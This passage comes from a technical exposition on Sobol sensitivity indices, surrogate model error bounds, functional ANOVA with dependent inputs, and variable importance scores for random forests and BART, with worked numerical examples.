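In the three-input function, replacing x1 changes the output by (x1 − z1)(x2 − 0.5). The mean square of this change is 1/6 × 1/12 = 1/72, and half of that is 1/144, which is 25% of the variance of 1/36. The formula also gives the error from fixing an input at a randomly drawn value. As a share of the variance, the mean squared error is on average twice the input's total index, or 50% for x1. Fixing x1 at 0.5 would reduce this to 25%.

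Hoyt and Owen compare three ways to estimate all p total indices from N comparisons per input. Drawing fresh pairs of points for every input takes 2Np evaluations, reusing each base point for all inputs takes N(p + 1), and changing one input at a time in rotation takes Np + 1. With ten inputs and N = 1,000, the three designs take 20,000, 11,000 and 10,001 evaluations. The designs with fewer evaluations are not always more efficient, because a single extreme output then enters several estimates at once. For some functions that are products of their inputs, fresh pairs estimated the sum of the indices more precisely per evaluation.

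The required N varies a lot between functions. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) discusses a competing method whose developers needed 10,000 runs to rank the five inputs of a rainfall model by total index, and more than 100,000 for a land-surface model with 45 inputs. The paper questions whether these cases prove the competing method's advantage, so the figures are only a rough guide. If one run takes a minute, 100,000 runs take 69 days. A fitted forest can make as many predictions in seconds, so the number of evaluations is often a minor concern for black-box regressors.

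The choice of formula also affects accuracy. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) varied the test function, the number of inputs, the sample size and other settings at random, and found Jansen's squared-difference formula, given above, among the most accurate. Its estimates also can't be negative, whereas sampling error can give the covariance formula a negative estimate, such as a first-order index of −0.01. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) warns of such estimates when the true index is close to zero.

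### Noisy data

Pick-freeze works for a computer simulation because the analyst can run the simulation at any input point. A regression data set contains outputs only for the observed rows, so the analyst cannot look up what Y would have been for a patient with the same record but a different age.

*Non-parametric estimation of the first-order Sobol indices with bootstrap bandwidth* (Solís, 2018) estimates the indices from the data alone. The method smooths Y against one input at a time and divides the variance of the fitted curve by the variance of Y. The result depends on the width of the window the smoother averages over. In simulations with 100 to 300 rows, choosing the width by cross-validation, the standard method, gave indices that were too low. Solís's bootstrap alternative removed most of this bias but gave indices that were too high with one type of smoother. A more basic limitation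 is that one-input curves yield only first-order indices. In the three-input function, for example, the curves for x1 and x2 would be flat.

Noise in the outputs biases estimates based on squared differences, even when the analyst can choose the points. If every output carries independent noise with variance σ², half the mean squared difference between two outputs rises by σ². Suppose the noise in the three-input example has variance 1/144, a quarter of the variance of f. The estimates for x1, x2 and x3 then approach 2/144, 2/144 and 4/144 instead of 1/144, 1/144 and 3/144, and the estimate for an input that does not appear in the function approaches 1/144. More data does not remove this bias. The covariance formula avoids it because the noise in one output is independent of the noise in the other, but noise still makes its estimates more variable.

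*Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings* (Horiguchi and Pratola, 2023) tests five sampling methods for estimating Shapley effects, a related measure that divides interaction effects among the inputs. On a test function with five inputs and no noise, all five methods gave estimates close to the true values. When the noise variance was a quarter of the function's variance, they did poorly, even with far more observations.

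### Surrogate models and their errors

When simulations are slow or data are noisy, the usual remedy is to fit a surrogate, also called a metamodel or emulator, and compute its indices instead. The surrogate is quick to run, can be evaluated at any input and returns no noise. Panin lists the steps: choose the input points, obtain the outputs, fit the surrogate, check its accuracy and calculate its indices. Gaussian processes, polynomial expansions and BART are common choices. Horiguchi and Pratola, who favour BART, report that Gaussian processes run into difficulty with as few as ten inputs and polynomials with more than about 25, while they fitted BART to 500 inputs, 250 of which affected the output.

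The indices then describe the surrogate. *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) separates the resulting bias, the metamodel error, from the sampling error of the Monte Carlo calculation. More samples reduce the sampling error, and exact formulas, which exist for tree ensembles and some Gaussian processes, eliminate it, but neither reduces the metamodel error. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) builds confidence intervals that cover both errors, but needs a guaranteed bound on the difference between the surrogate and the original. *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (2016) computes the index for many functions drawn from the posterior of a Gaussian process. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty due to the surrogate, and the analyst can raise N until the sampling error is negligible by comparison.

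Panin proved an error bound for Sobol indices computed from any surrogate. Let R² measure how accurately the surrogate predicts the noiseless function over the chosen input distribution. Then every first-order, higher-order and total index is within √(1 − R²) of its true value, or within 1 − R² if the true value is 0 or 1.

| R² of the surrogate | Largest possible error of any index | Largest possible error if the true index is 0 or 1 |
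|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

These guarantees are weaker than most people would expect from such values of R². A surrogate that explains 90% of the variance could in principle give an index of 0.3 for an input whose true index is 0.6. Panin shows that some functions reach the general bound, so a tighter one would need more information about the function. The bound for a true index of zero implies that an input is active if its estimated total index exceeds 1 − R².

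For example, suppose an additive surrogate for the three-input function reproduces the x3 term perfectly but omits the interaction. Its R² is 0.75, which many analysts would accept, but its total indices are 0 for x1 and x2 and 1 for x3, each off by 0.25. Drawing more samples from the surrogate would not reveal the missing interaction.

A surrogate can have correct Sobol indices even if its R² is poor. In Panin's example, the function is f(x) = x1 on two uniform inputs, and the surrogate is sin(2πx1). The surrogate predicts f very badly, but all their indices agree because both functions depend on x1 alone.

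Noise also makes the fit improve more slowly as data accumulate. For surrogates made of sine and cosine terms, Panin derives how fast the bound on the mean squared error of an index shrinks. With three inputs and a function with roughly three well-behaved derivatives, ten times as many observations shrink the bound by a factor of about five if the outputs are noisy, and by a factor close to a hundred, apart from a logarithmic term, if they are not.

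This applies to every black-box regressor, because a fitted f is a surrogate for the regression function m. With noisy data, however, the test R² doesn't measure how close f is to m. If the test R² is 0.6, f might equal m, with noise making up the remaining 40% of the variance, and the indices would then be exact. Or there might be no noise and f might miss 40% of the variance of m, and an index could then be off by as much as 0.63.

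## Functional ANOVA when inputs depend on one another

Inputs are rarely independent outside designed experiments. Older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, and safety or cost limits often rule out some combinations of inputs to an engineering simulation. The averaging formula for functional ANOVA still produces components that add up to f when inputs are dependent, but these components no longer separate main effects from interactions.

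### Why conditional averages fail

Suppose a function of two inputs is f0 + f1 + f2 + f12, where f1 and f2 are its main effects and f12 is its interaction. Averaging it with X1 held at x1 gives

E[f(X) | X1 = x1] = f0 + f1(x1) + E[f2(X2) | X1 = x1] + E[f12(X1, X2) | X1 = x1].

With independent inputs the last two terms are zero, so subtracting f0 leaves the main effect of X1. If X2 tends to be high when X1 is high, the third term varies with x1, and the formula counts part of the effect of X2 as an effect of X1. Likewise, it counts part of the effect of X1 as an effect of X2. The interaction is whatever remains, so it has to cancel the double counting.

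*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) shows this with a linear function of two correlated normal inputs. If f = X1 + X2, and the inputs each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives main effects of 1.5x1 and 1.5x2 and an interaction of −0.5x1 − 0.5x2, although f has no interaction. The variances of these components are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, but the variance of f is 3.

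The formula also gives components to inputs that the function does not depend on. If f = X1 and X2 has a correlation of 0.8 with X1, then X2 gets a main effect of 0.8x2, and an interaction of −0.8x2 cancels it.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007) developed the usual repair. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) recount in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Stone's work already contained the central condition, and Hooker turned it into a least-squares problem: choose one component gu for every set of inputs u so as to minimise

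E[(f(X) − Σ gu(Xu))²],

subject to hierarchical orthogonality. This condition requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its inputs. An interaction of X1 and X2 must therefore be uncorrelated with X1, X1², sin(X2) and every other function of one of them alone. The main effects of X1 and X2 may be correlated with each other, because neither set of inputs contains the other.

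An equivalent condition, which is easier to check, is that each component averages to zero over any one of its inputs, given the values of its other inputs. The same condition applies when inputs are independent, but here the average uses the input's conditional distribution, which changes with the values of the others. The component for the full set of inputs absorbs whatever the other components leave, so the minimum of the least-squares problem is zero and the components still add up to f exactly.

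With two inputs, the sum of the constant and the main effects is the best additive approximation to f, and the interaction is the error of that approximation. Each main effect depends on the other:

f1(x1) = E[f(X) − f2(X2) | X1 = x1] − f0

f2(x2) = E[f(X) − f1(X1) | X2 = x2] − f0

These equations have to be solved together, so working from the smallest sets upwards no longer gives the answer. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) derives a coupled system of this kind for any number of inputs. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) solve the two-input case by starting with f2 = 0, computing f1 from the first equation, putting it into the second to get f2, and repeating until the functions stop changing.

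The repair fixes both examples above. For f = X1 + X2, the main effects are x1 and x2 and the interaction is zero. For f = X1, the main effect of the correlated input X2 is zero. More generally, the main effects of an additive function are its own terms, up to constants, however its inputs are correlated.

The solution is unique under conditions on the joint distribution. In the classical version, the inputs lie in a box and their joint density stays between two positive constants. Chastaing and colleagues use a weaker condition. For every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, the joint density must be at least M times the product of the two groups' densities, for some fixed M above zero. For example, two inputs meet this condition if 5% of cases come from a distribution in which they are independent and each input has the same individual distribution as in the other cases.

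Because some components are correlated, their variances need not add up to the variance of f. Chastaing and colleagues therefore define the share of a component by covariance:

Su = Cov(fu(Xu), f(X)) / Var(f(X)).

These shares always add up to 1, because the components add up to f. With independent inputs they are the ordinary Sobol indices.

### The product of two correlated inputs

Let f = X1X2, where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The mean of f is r. If X1 = x, then X2 has mean rx and variance 1 − r², which gives two conditional averages:

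E[X1X2 | X1 = x] = rx²

E[X2² − 1 | X1 = x] = r²(x² − 1)

The first average minus f0 is r(x² − 1), so it is natural to look for main effects of the form a(x² − 1). By symmetry, both inputs have the same a. Putting this form into the equation for f1 gives

a(x² − 1) = r(x² − 1) − ar²(x² − 1),

so a = r − ar², and therefore a = r/(1 + r²). Bénard gives the same formula, as part of a larger example. The interaction is the remainder, x1x2 − r − a(x1² − 1) − a(x2² − 1).

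At r = 0.5, a is 0.4. Starting from f2 = 0, the alternating method approaches this value quickly, giving 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and then 0.398.

The variance of X1X2 is 1 + r², or 1.25 at r = 0.5. Each main effect has the form a(x² − 1) with a = 0.4. Since x² − 1 has variance 2, each main effect has variance 2a² = 0.32. The covariance between the two main effects is 2a²r² = 0.08, so each input's share is (0.32 + 0.08)/1.25 = 32%. The interaction is uncorrelated with both main effects and has variance 0.45, which is the remaining 36%.

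| Correlation r | a | Share of X1 | Share of X2 | Share of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% |

As r approaches 1, X1X2 approaches X1², which can be predicted from either input alone. A negative correlation of the same size gives the same shares, but a is negative, so the main effects change sign.

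First-order and total Sobol indices still exist for dependent inputs, since both are defined by conditional variances, but the difference between them no longer measures interaction. When the correlation r between X1 and X2 is 0.5, the first-order index of X1 is 40% and its total index is 60%. At r = 0.8, the first-order index rises to 78% and the total index falls to 22%. The total index is the smaller of the two at r = 0.8 because X2 already provides most of the information that X1 would add.

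### Whether main effects describe the function or the inputs

Every row of the table uses the same function, X1X2, and only the distribution of the inputs changes. Yet the decomposition goes from pure interaction to almost no interaction, so a main effect of 0.4(x² − 1) may not be a property of the function at all.

The additive formula 0.5 + 0.4(x1² − 1) + 0.4(x2² − 1) is useful for prediction because it explains 64% of the variance of x1x2 at r = 0.5, so most of the variation in the output can be described without an interaction. Bénard explains that the main effects grow because, when the inputs are correlated, either one alone can partly estimate their product.

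The same curve is misleading about what happens when someone changes X1. If X2 stays fixed, raising X1 by one unit changes the output by X2, which is zero on average. The U-shape appears only because X2 usually moves with X1. The additive formula is also inaccurate at unusual combinations of inputs. At x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, it predicts 2.9, while the product is −4.

A functional ANOVA decomposition always depends to some extent on the input distribution. Even with independent inputs, the variance shares in the measles example changed completely with the rates of exposure and immunisation. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) considers the case where analysts have several candidate distributions and no basis for choosing among them, and so have several different decompositions of one function. When inputs are correlated, analysts must also choose how to classify variation that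 either main effects or an interaction could describe. Hierarchical orthogonality always assigns it to main effects, which Bénard counts as an advantage because it keeps decompositions simple.

Hierarchical orthogonality is still a convention. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, point out that it follows from a choice made at each step of their construction, and that a different choice could lead to a different decomposition. The main effects therefore describe how the function behaves over a particular population. They are suitable for summarising predictions in that population but, unless the function is additive, not for predicting the result of an intervention.

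### Two objections from Owen and Prieur

Owen and Prieur raise two objections to measuring importance this way. They call the density condition "very problematic" because it fails in many ordinary cases. It rules out holes, which are combinations of values that never occur together even though each value occurs separately. Inputs spread evenly over the triangle where x1 ≤ x2 violate it, and so do all correlated normal inputs, including those in the product example. With r = 0.5, the joint density at (3, −3) is about 0.00014 times the product of the separate densities, and the ratio falls towards zero further out, so no positive M works.

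Il Idrissi and colleagues answer this objection by proving existence and uniqueness under two other conditions. The first, roughly, is that no input is an exact function of the others. The second is that a matrix of correlations between groups of inputs is positive definite. The matrix is built from the strongest correlation between any function of one group and any function of another, after removing what the groups have in common. For two normal inputs the strongest correlation is |r|, so the second condition holds whenever |r| is below 1. It also holds for the triangle, where the strongest correlation is 0.5.

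The proof replaces orthogonal projections with oblique ones. Taking a conditional expectation is like dropping a perpendicular onto an axis, which gives the right coordinate only if the axes are at right angles. When inputs depend on one another, the axes are slanted, and each coordinate has to be read off parallel to the other axes, which is what an oblique projection does.

The conditions that Il Idrissi and colleagues call "very mild" are stricter than that when there are more than two inputs. For three normal inputs with equal positive correlations, the matrix is positive definite only if the correlation is below 1/3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Bénard writes out a decomposition for a function of six normal inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.5, a case well outside the condition. The first objection is therefore strong against the original theorem but much weaker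 against the decomposition itself.

The second objection is that shares can be negative. An input that the function ignores gets a share of zero, so it ranks above any input that the function uses but that has a negative share. This can happen even with linear functions. Their main effects are βjXj, apart from constants, so the covariance share of Xj is the Hoffman–Pratt product and has the defects described earlier. For example, if Y = X1 − 0.5X2 and the inputs have a correlation of 0.8, X2 gets a share of −33%.

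Chastaing and colleagues suggest reporting the variance and covariance parts of each share separately. For X2 in this example, these are 56% and −89%. X2 has a sizeable effect of its own, but it mostly offsets the effect of X1, so removing the term −0.5X2 would raise the output variance from 0.45 to 1. A negative share is therefore meaningful, but ranking inputs by such shares makes little sense. Il Idrissi and colleagues likewise propose four separate indices to distinguish the effects of interactions from those of dependence. Owen and Prieur prefer Shapley effects, which are never negative.

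The second objection does not affect the components. An analyst can plot the main effect of X2 and see that it slopes downwards without converting the effect into a percentage.

### Explicit formulas for the components

Even where the decomposition exists, computing it was difficult for a long time. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, approximated the components numerically by selecting from a large set of simple functions. Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm estimates them for tree ensembles. Two papers from 2026 instead give explicit building blocks for the components.

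Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, treat inputs that take a limited number of values. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, let si be +1 if xi = 0 and −1 if xi = 1. The building blocks are the constant 1 and

s1/p1(x1), s2/p2(x2) and s1s2/p12(x1, x2),

where the denominators are the probabilities of the observed values. Dividing by the probability is what produces hierarchical orthogonality. To average the last block over x2 at a fixed x1, each value is weighted by its conditional probability p12(x1, x2)/p1(x1). The joint probability cancels, and what remains is s1/p1(x1) times the sum of s2 over its two values, which is zero.

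Finding the components is then a matter of solving linear equations for the coefficients of the blocks. Suppose f is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the inputs agree in 80% of cases:

| x1, x2 | Probability | f | Constant | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
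| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The interaction averages to zero at each value of x1, since 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. Allocating the variance by covariance gives each input 42% and the interaction 17%. If all four combinations were equally likely, the two inputs and the interaction would each get a third.

The system has one unknown for each possible combination of input values. Ferrere and colleagues consider it solvable on standard computers up to about 10,000 combinations; thirteen yes-or-no inputs give 8,192. Larger tables contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and for these the method needs as many blocks as there are distinct rows. Ferrere and colleagues applied it to a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 black-or-white pixels.

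The decomposition is unique if every combination of values can occur. Ferrere and colleagues present it as valid, though no longer unique, when some combinations are impossible. However, the cancellation relies on summing over all combinations, so it can fail in that case. If the only possible points in an example of Owen and Prieur's, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), are equally likely, the interaction block takes the values 3, −3 and −3. Its average is −1 rather than 0, which violates hierarchical orthogonality. The analyst can avoid the problem by leaving that block out, since the constant and two main effects can reproduce any function on these three points. Ferrere and colleagues recommend favouring low-order components, and this example requires doing so to get a correct answer.

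*Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends the idea to continuous inputs between −1 and 1. The blocks for a set of inputs u are products of Legendre polynomials, one per input, divided by the joint density of the inputs in u. Legendre polynomials of degree one and above average to zero over the interval when all points count equally. Dividing by the density cancels the density weighting, as dividing by the probability did for categories.

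Ferrere and colleagues prove that these blocks form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in them, and a small change in the function causes only a small change in the coefficients. Combining the blocks for a given set of inputs produces exactly the functions that can be components for that set. The theorem assumes the classical density condition, in which the inputs lie in a box and their joint density stays between two positive bounds, so it doesn't cover normal inputs.

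One way to estimate the components of a black-box regressor is to evaluate it on a sample of rows, estimate the input densities, keep only low-order interactions and low-degree polynomials, and fit the coefficients by least squares. Keeping pairwise interactions and polynomials up to degree five gives 741 coefficients for eight inputs and more than 81,000 for 81 inputs.

They tested this on six real data sets, including interactions between at most two inputs. For XGBoost models, the estimated components explained 85% to 92% of the variance of the predictions. In a separate test with known components, the method correctly attributed almost no influence to an irrelevant input that was correlated with the two relevant ones, as did the established methods they compared it with.

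Ferrere and colleagues call the estimator a proof of concept, and it lacks a statistical theory. They do not show how fast its error shrinks as the sample grows, how to choose the number of polynomials, or how errors in the estimated densities affect the components. The question about density errors may matter most in practice, because the method divides by a small and poorly estimated number where data are scarce. The estimator also has no step for discarding pairs of inputs that don't interact.

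### Counterfactual explainability

All these decompositions use only the function and the joint distribution of the inputs, so they cannot reflect why the inputs are correlated. Gao and Zhao give the example of two identical videos on an online platform, one of them an unauthorised copy. The credit for any effect the videos have should go to the original, but the joint distribution cannot show which one that is. Hierarchical orthogonality gives no unique answer here, because each input is an exact function of the other.

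Their alternative, counterfactual explainability, starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. Substituting these functions into one another gives the output as a function of the noise terms alone. The noise terms are assumed independent, so the ordinary functional ANOVA applies, and the explainability of an input is the total Sobol index of its noise term.

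In the product example, suppose X1 causes X2, with r = 0.5. Then X1 = E1 and X2 = 0.5E1 + 0.87E2, where E1 and E2 are independent standard normal variables, and the product is 0.5E1² + 0.87E1E2. The first term gives E1 a main effect with variance 0.5, and the second is an interaction with variance 0.75.

| Decomposition of X1X2 at r = 0.5 | X1 alone | X2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 32% | 32% | 36% |
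| Counterfactual, X1 causes X2 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Counterfactual, X2 causes X1 | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The explainability of X1 is 100% if it is the cause and 60% if it is the effect. None of these numbers can be negative. In the earlier example of an input with a zero coefficient, the explainability of X2 is either 0.64 or 0, depending on the causal graph, which matches Grömping's two causal answers.

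However, the answer depends on a causal graph that may not be testable from the data. Gao and Zhao show this with their earlier example, the product of two independent inputs that are each −1 or 1. If neither input causes the other, explainability equals the total index, which is 100% for both. But X2 could also be X1 times a random sign. The data would look the same, but the output would equal the random sign, so X2's explainability would be 100% and X1's would be zero.

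Knowing the graph is still not enough to determine an input's explainability. Suppose X1 is −1 or 1 and causes the output, which equals X1 plus a random term that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. If the random term stays the same when X1 changes, the explainability of X1 is 50%. If its sign flips when X1 changes, the explainability is 100%. Data cannot distinguish these two models, because nobody observes the same case under both values of X1. Gao and Zhao assume comonotonicity, meaning that a case that would rank high under one value of the cause would also rank high under any other. This assumption selects the first model and makes explainability computable from data, but they acknowledge that it may be false in applications.

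They applied the method to the incomes of US-born adults in 1994 and 2018. In their graph, sex and race affect education, and all three affect income. Across age groups, education explained 5.4% to 15.7% of the variance of log income, sex 1.3% to 9.3%, and race little or nothing. The estimate for sex stayed roughly the same when they removed other variables from the graph, as their theory predicts for a variable without causes in the graph. Shapley values for sex were less stable. Two other ways of estimating the same quantities gave considerably different results, so the percentages are uncertain even if the graph is correct and comonotonicity holds.

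## Split counts, impurity importance and permutation importance in tree ensembles

To find out which inputs matter to a forest, analysts usually read a score that the software supplies with the model rather than compute a functional ANOVA. The score may be the number of splits on an input, the total reduction in squared error from those splits, or the rise in prediction error after shuffling the input's values. All three take little computation. Their inventors proposed them as rules of thumb, and statisticians only later worked out what they estimate, which depends on whether the inputs interact and whether they are correlated.

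### Split counts

The split count of input j is the number of splits on xj in all the trees of an ensemble. BART produces many ensembles, so the analyst averages over the N posterior draws:

Countj = (1/N) Σ (number of splits on xj in draw d), summed over d = 1, …, N.

Horiguchi and colleagues tested split counts on the function (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) + 0.5(x3 − 0.5). They fitted BART to data from it and counted the splits in 1,000 posterior draws. The counts were higher for x1 and x2 than for x3, which is the wrong ranking by both first-order and total Sobol indices. The input x3 accounts for 75% of the variance, while x1 and x2 have total indices of 25% each.

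One reason is that the count ignores how much each split changes the prediction. Three cuts on x1 that each move the output by 0.1 count for more than one cut on x3 that moves it by 10. Interactions also need many cuts. To approximate the product of x1 and x2, a tree has to cut both variables within the same branch. A cut on x2 on one side of a cut on x1 has no effect on the other side, so the trees have to repeat it.

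Horiguchi and colleagues also proved that, if the inputs are independent, averaging an ensemble over every input except xj gives a step function of xj with as many jumps as the ensemble has distinct cut-points on xj. The first-order Sobol index is the variance of this step function divided by the total variance. In the three-input example, the step function for x1 can have dozens of tiny jumps and almost no variance, which gives a high count and an index near zero. The count is thus similar to a crude first-order index that treats all jumps as equally large.

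The same researchers compared rankings on test functions with known Sobol indices. Their discrepancy measure adds 2 for each pair of inputs in the wrong order, with an allowance for ties. On a standard function with five active inputs, 250 rows and little noise, rankings by split count averaged 5.4 out of a possible 20, while rankings by Sobol indices computed from the same BART fits averaged 1.0. With 50 rows, the averages were 8.6 and 2.5. Counts did much better on some other functions when data were plentiful, but their only advantage is speed. BART's inventors suggested fitting fewer trees so that inputs have to compete for splits, which helps in practice but has no theoretical justification.

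### Impurity importance

Impurity importance weights each split by what it achieves. Suppose a node A contains a share pA of the training rows. A split sends a share q of those rows to the left, and the average outputs on the two sides are a and b. The split lowers the variance within the node by q(1 − q)(a − b)². The importance of input j in one tree is

MDIj = Σ pA q(1 − q)(a − b)², summed over all nodes that split on xj,

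and the forest's score is the average over its trees. It is the default importance score for random forests in scikit-learn, the most widely used Python library for machine learning.

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, shows that the scores from a tree add up neatly:

Var(Y) = MDI1 + … + MDIp + mean squared error on the training rows.

Dividing by Var(Y) therefore gives shares that sum to the tree's R² on its training data. The allocation among inputs can be arbitrary, even though the result resembles the variance decomposition that linear regression provides for uncorrelated inputs.

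If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the function that equals 1 when both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise has mean 1/4 and variance 3/16. A tree can reproduce it exactly with two splits. If the first split is on x1, the average output is 0 on the left and 1/2 on the right, so the split reduces the variance by 1/4 × (1/2)² = 1/16. The second split, on x2 in the right half, separates the outputs of 0 from the outputs of 1. It lowers the variance there by 1/4, and the node holds half the rows, so x2 gets credit for a reduction of 1/8, or 2/16.

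| First split | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| On x1 | 1/16 | 2/16 |
| On x2 | 2/16 | 1/16 |

Both trees compute the same function, which is symmetric in the two inputs, yet in each tree one input is twice as important as the other. In the functional ANOVA, the two main effects and the interaction each have variance 1/16. The input at the top of the tree is credited only with its main effect, while the input below it is credited with its own main effect and the whole interaction. This contradicts the common reading of a tree's top split as the most important one.

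Scornet proves that valid trees for the product of two uniform inputs also disagree, however deep they grow, by about 8% of the function's variance. The disagreement is total for the earlier product of two independent inputs that are each −1 or 1. A tree that starts with x1 gives x1 a score of zero and x2 all of the variance, and a tree that starts with x2 does the reverse.

A forest reduces the problem because it considers a random subset of inputs at each split, so some trees start with x1 and others with x2. In the table's example, the average over many trees is 1.5/16 for each input, which divides the interaction equally. Scornet therefore recommends averaging importance scores over many trees, even when a single tree predicts well enough. If the function is not symmetric in the two inputs, however, the division depends on how often the algorithm chooses each order.

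### When impurity importance is a variance decomposition

Scornet's main theorem covers functions without interactions. If the regression function is m1(X1) + … + mp(Xp) and the inputs are independent and uniform, then

MDIj → Var(mj(Xj))

as the number of rows grows, provided that the trees are deep but each leaf still holds many rows. For a linear function the limit is βj²vj, the same as in linear regression with uncorrelated inputs. Every tree gives the same limit. The order of the splits doesn't matter, because cutting on one input leaves the variance due to the others unchanged. In this setting, impurity importance divided by Var(m(X)) is the first-order Sobol index.

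The condition on leaf size is restrictive because random forests often grow their trees until each leaf holds one or a few rows. With one row per leaf, the training error is zero and the scores add up to Var(m(X)) + σ². If the noise has the same variance as the regression function, half of the total importance comes from noise, which the trees have distributed among the inputs. Scornet advises never computing the score from fully grown trees.

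When inputs are correlated, importance again depends on the order of the cuts, even if the function is additive. Suppose (X1, X2) is uniform over two squares, one where both inputs are below 0.5 and one where both are above, so that the inputs have a correlation of 0.75. Let the output be X1 + X2 with no noise. A first cut on x1 at 0.5 separates the squares, which also removes most of the variation in x2. By Scornet's formulas, x1 then gets 93% of the variance and x2 gets 7%. Cutting on x2 first reverses the figures. The first of the correlated inputs used in the tree gets credit for the variance they share, as does the first input entered in sequential sums of squares.

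Correlation can also give importance to an input that the function ignores. Suppose the inputs again lie in the two squares, but the output is x1 alone and the algorithm considers one randomly drawn input at each split. In half the trees, the first split must use x2, and that split removes 75% of the variance. Once the tree has separated the squares, x2 is useless, so its average score is 37.5%. LMG, the average of sequential shares over all orders, would give x2 28% here. This probably helps explain Grömping's finding that importance scores from standard random forests resemble LMG, since both methods credit a correlated substitute whenever it comes first.

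### Bias toward inputs with many split points

Suppose none of the inputs in a node of 100 rows is related to the output. A binary input allows only one cut, which reduces the training variance by about 1% on average by chance. A continuous input allows 99 cuts, and the algorithm takes the best of them, so the chance reduction is several times larger. Deep trees contain many small nodes where this happens, and impurity importance adds up all these reductions.

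Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, explain the bias in impurity importance by writing a tree as a linear regression. The regression has one column for every split, with one value for rows that go left, another for rows that go right and zero for rows that never reach the split, and it reproduces the tree's predictions. The impurity importance of input j, divided by Var(Y), is the R² of a regression on the columns of input j alone, measured on the training rows. An input with many splits has many columns that can overfit those rows, which raises its R² and therefore its importance.

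In one simulation, the only relevant input was a coin flip, which explained 10% of the output's variance. The other four inputs were irrelevant but had 4, 10, 20 and infinitely many possible values. Of the five importance scores compared, only impurity importance failed to identify the coin flip as the relevant input.

Another simulation had 100 inputs, 50 of them correlated with one another, and only six of those 50 affected the output. With a weak signal and a high correlation, impurity importance ranked independent noise inputs above those six. This is compatible with Scornet's result that positive correlation raises the importance of a group of inputs, because that result concerns the group's total. Here the total is divided among 50 inputs that can replace one another in splits, while the impurity reductions that an independent noise input achieves by chance are all credited to that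 input.

Earlier corrections added artificial noise inputs as a benchmark or measured the reductions on rows that a tree had not used. Agarwal and colleagues go further with a score called MDI+, which they compute for each tree as follows:

1. Build the columns from the tree's splits and add each input itself as a further column, so that smooth trends don't have to be assembled from steps.
2. Fit a regularised regression to these columns, meaning one that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression is the usual choice for numerical outputs.
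3. For input j, hold the columns of all other inputs at their averages and predict each row with coefficients estimated without that row.
4. Compare these predictions with the outputs, using R² or another measure of accuracy.

They tested MDI+ on simulated outputs combined with inputs from four real data sets. MDI+ often beat the next best importance score by more than 10% at separating inputs that affected the output from those that did not. They also predicted the effects of 24 cancer drugs from the activity of 5,000 genes in 472 cell lines, using 32 random divisions into training and test data. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the fewest distinct genes in its top ten across the 32 divisions, so its rankings were the most stable.

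These are good results for finding relevant inputs, though they come from the method's developers. They don't show that MDI+ divides variance correctly among those inputs. MDI+ still assigns the column for a split on x2 entirely to x2, even when the split applies only where x1 exceeds 0.5. In the two-tree example, whichever input is lower in the tree therefore still gets the credit for the interaction.

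### Three versions of permutation importance

Permutation importance needs only predictions, so it works for any regressor. Shuffling an input's column breaks its link with the output and also with the other inputs. The score is the resulting rise in squared error:

MDAj = (1/n) Σ [(Yi − f(Xi with xj shuffled))² − (Yi − f(Xi))²].

Bénard and colleagues read the code of four popular random forest packages and found three different definitions of permutation importance. Two of the definitions use out-of-bag rows, the rows that a tree's random resample left out, which serve as test data for that tree.

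| Version | Packages | Whose error | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train/test | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC | the whole forest | separate test set |
| Breiman–Cutler | randomForest, ranger, randomForestSRC | each tree separately, then averaged | out-of-bag |
| Ishwaran–Kogalur | randomForestSRC | the forest of trees that did not train on the row | out-of-bag |

The randomForest package also offers a normalised score, which divides the rise in error by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable because that standard deviation is near zero for an input with no influence, which could give the input a high score.

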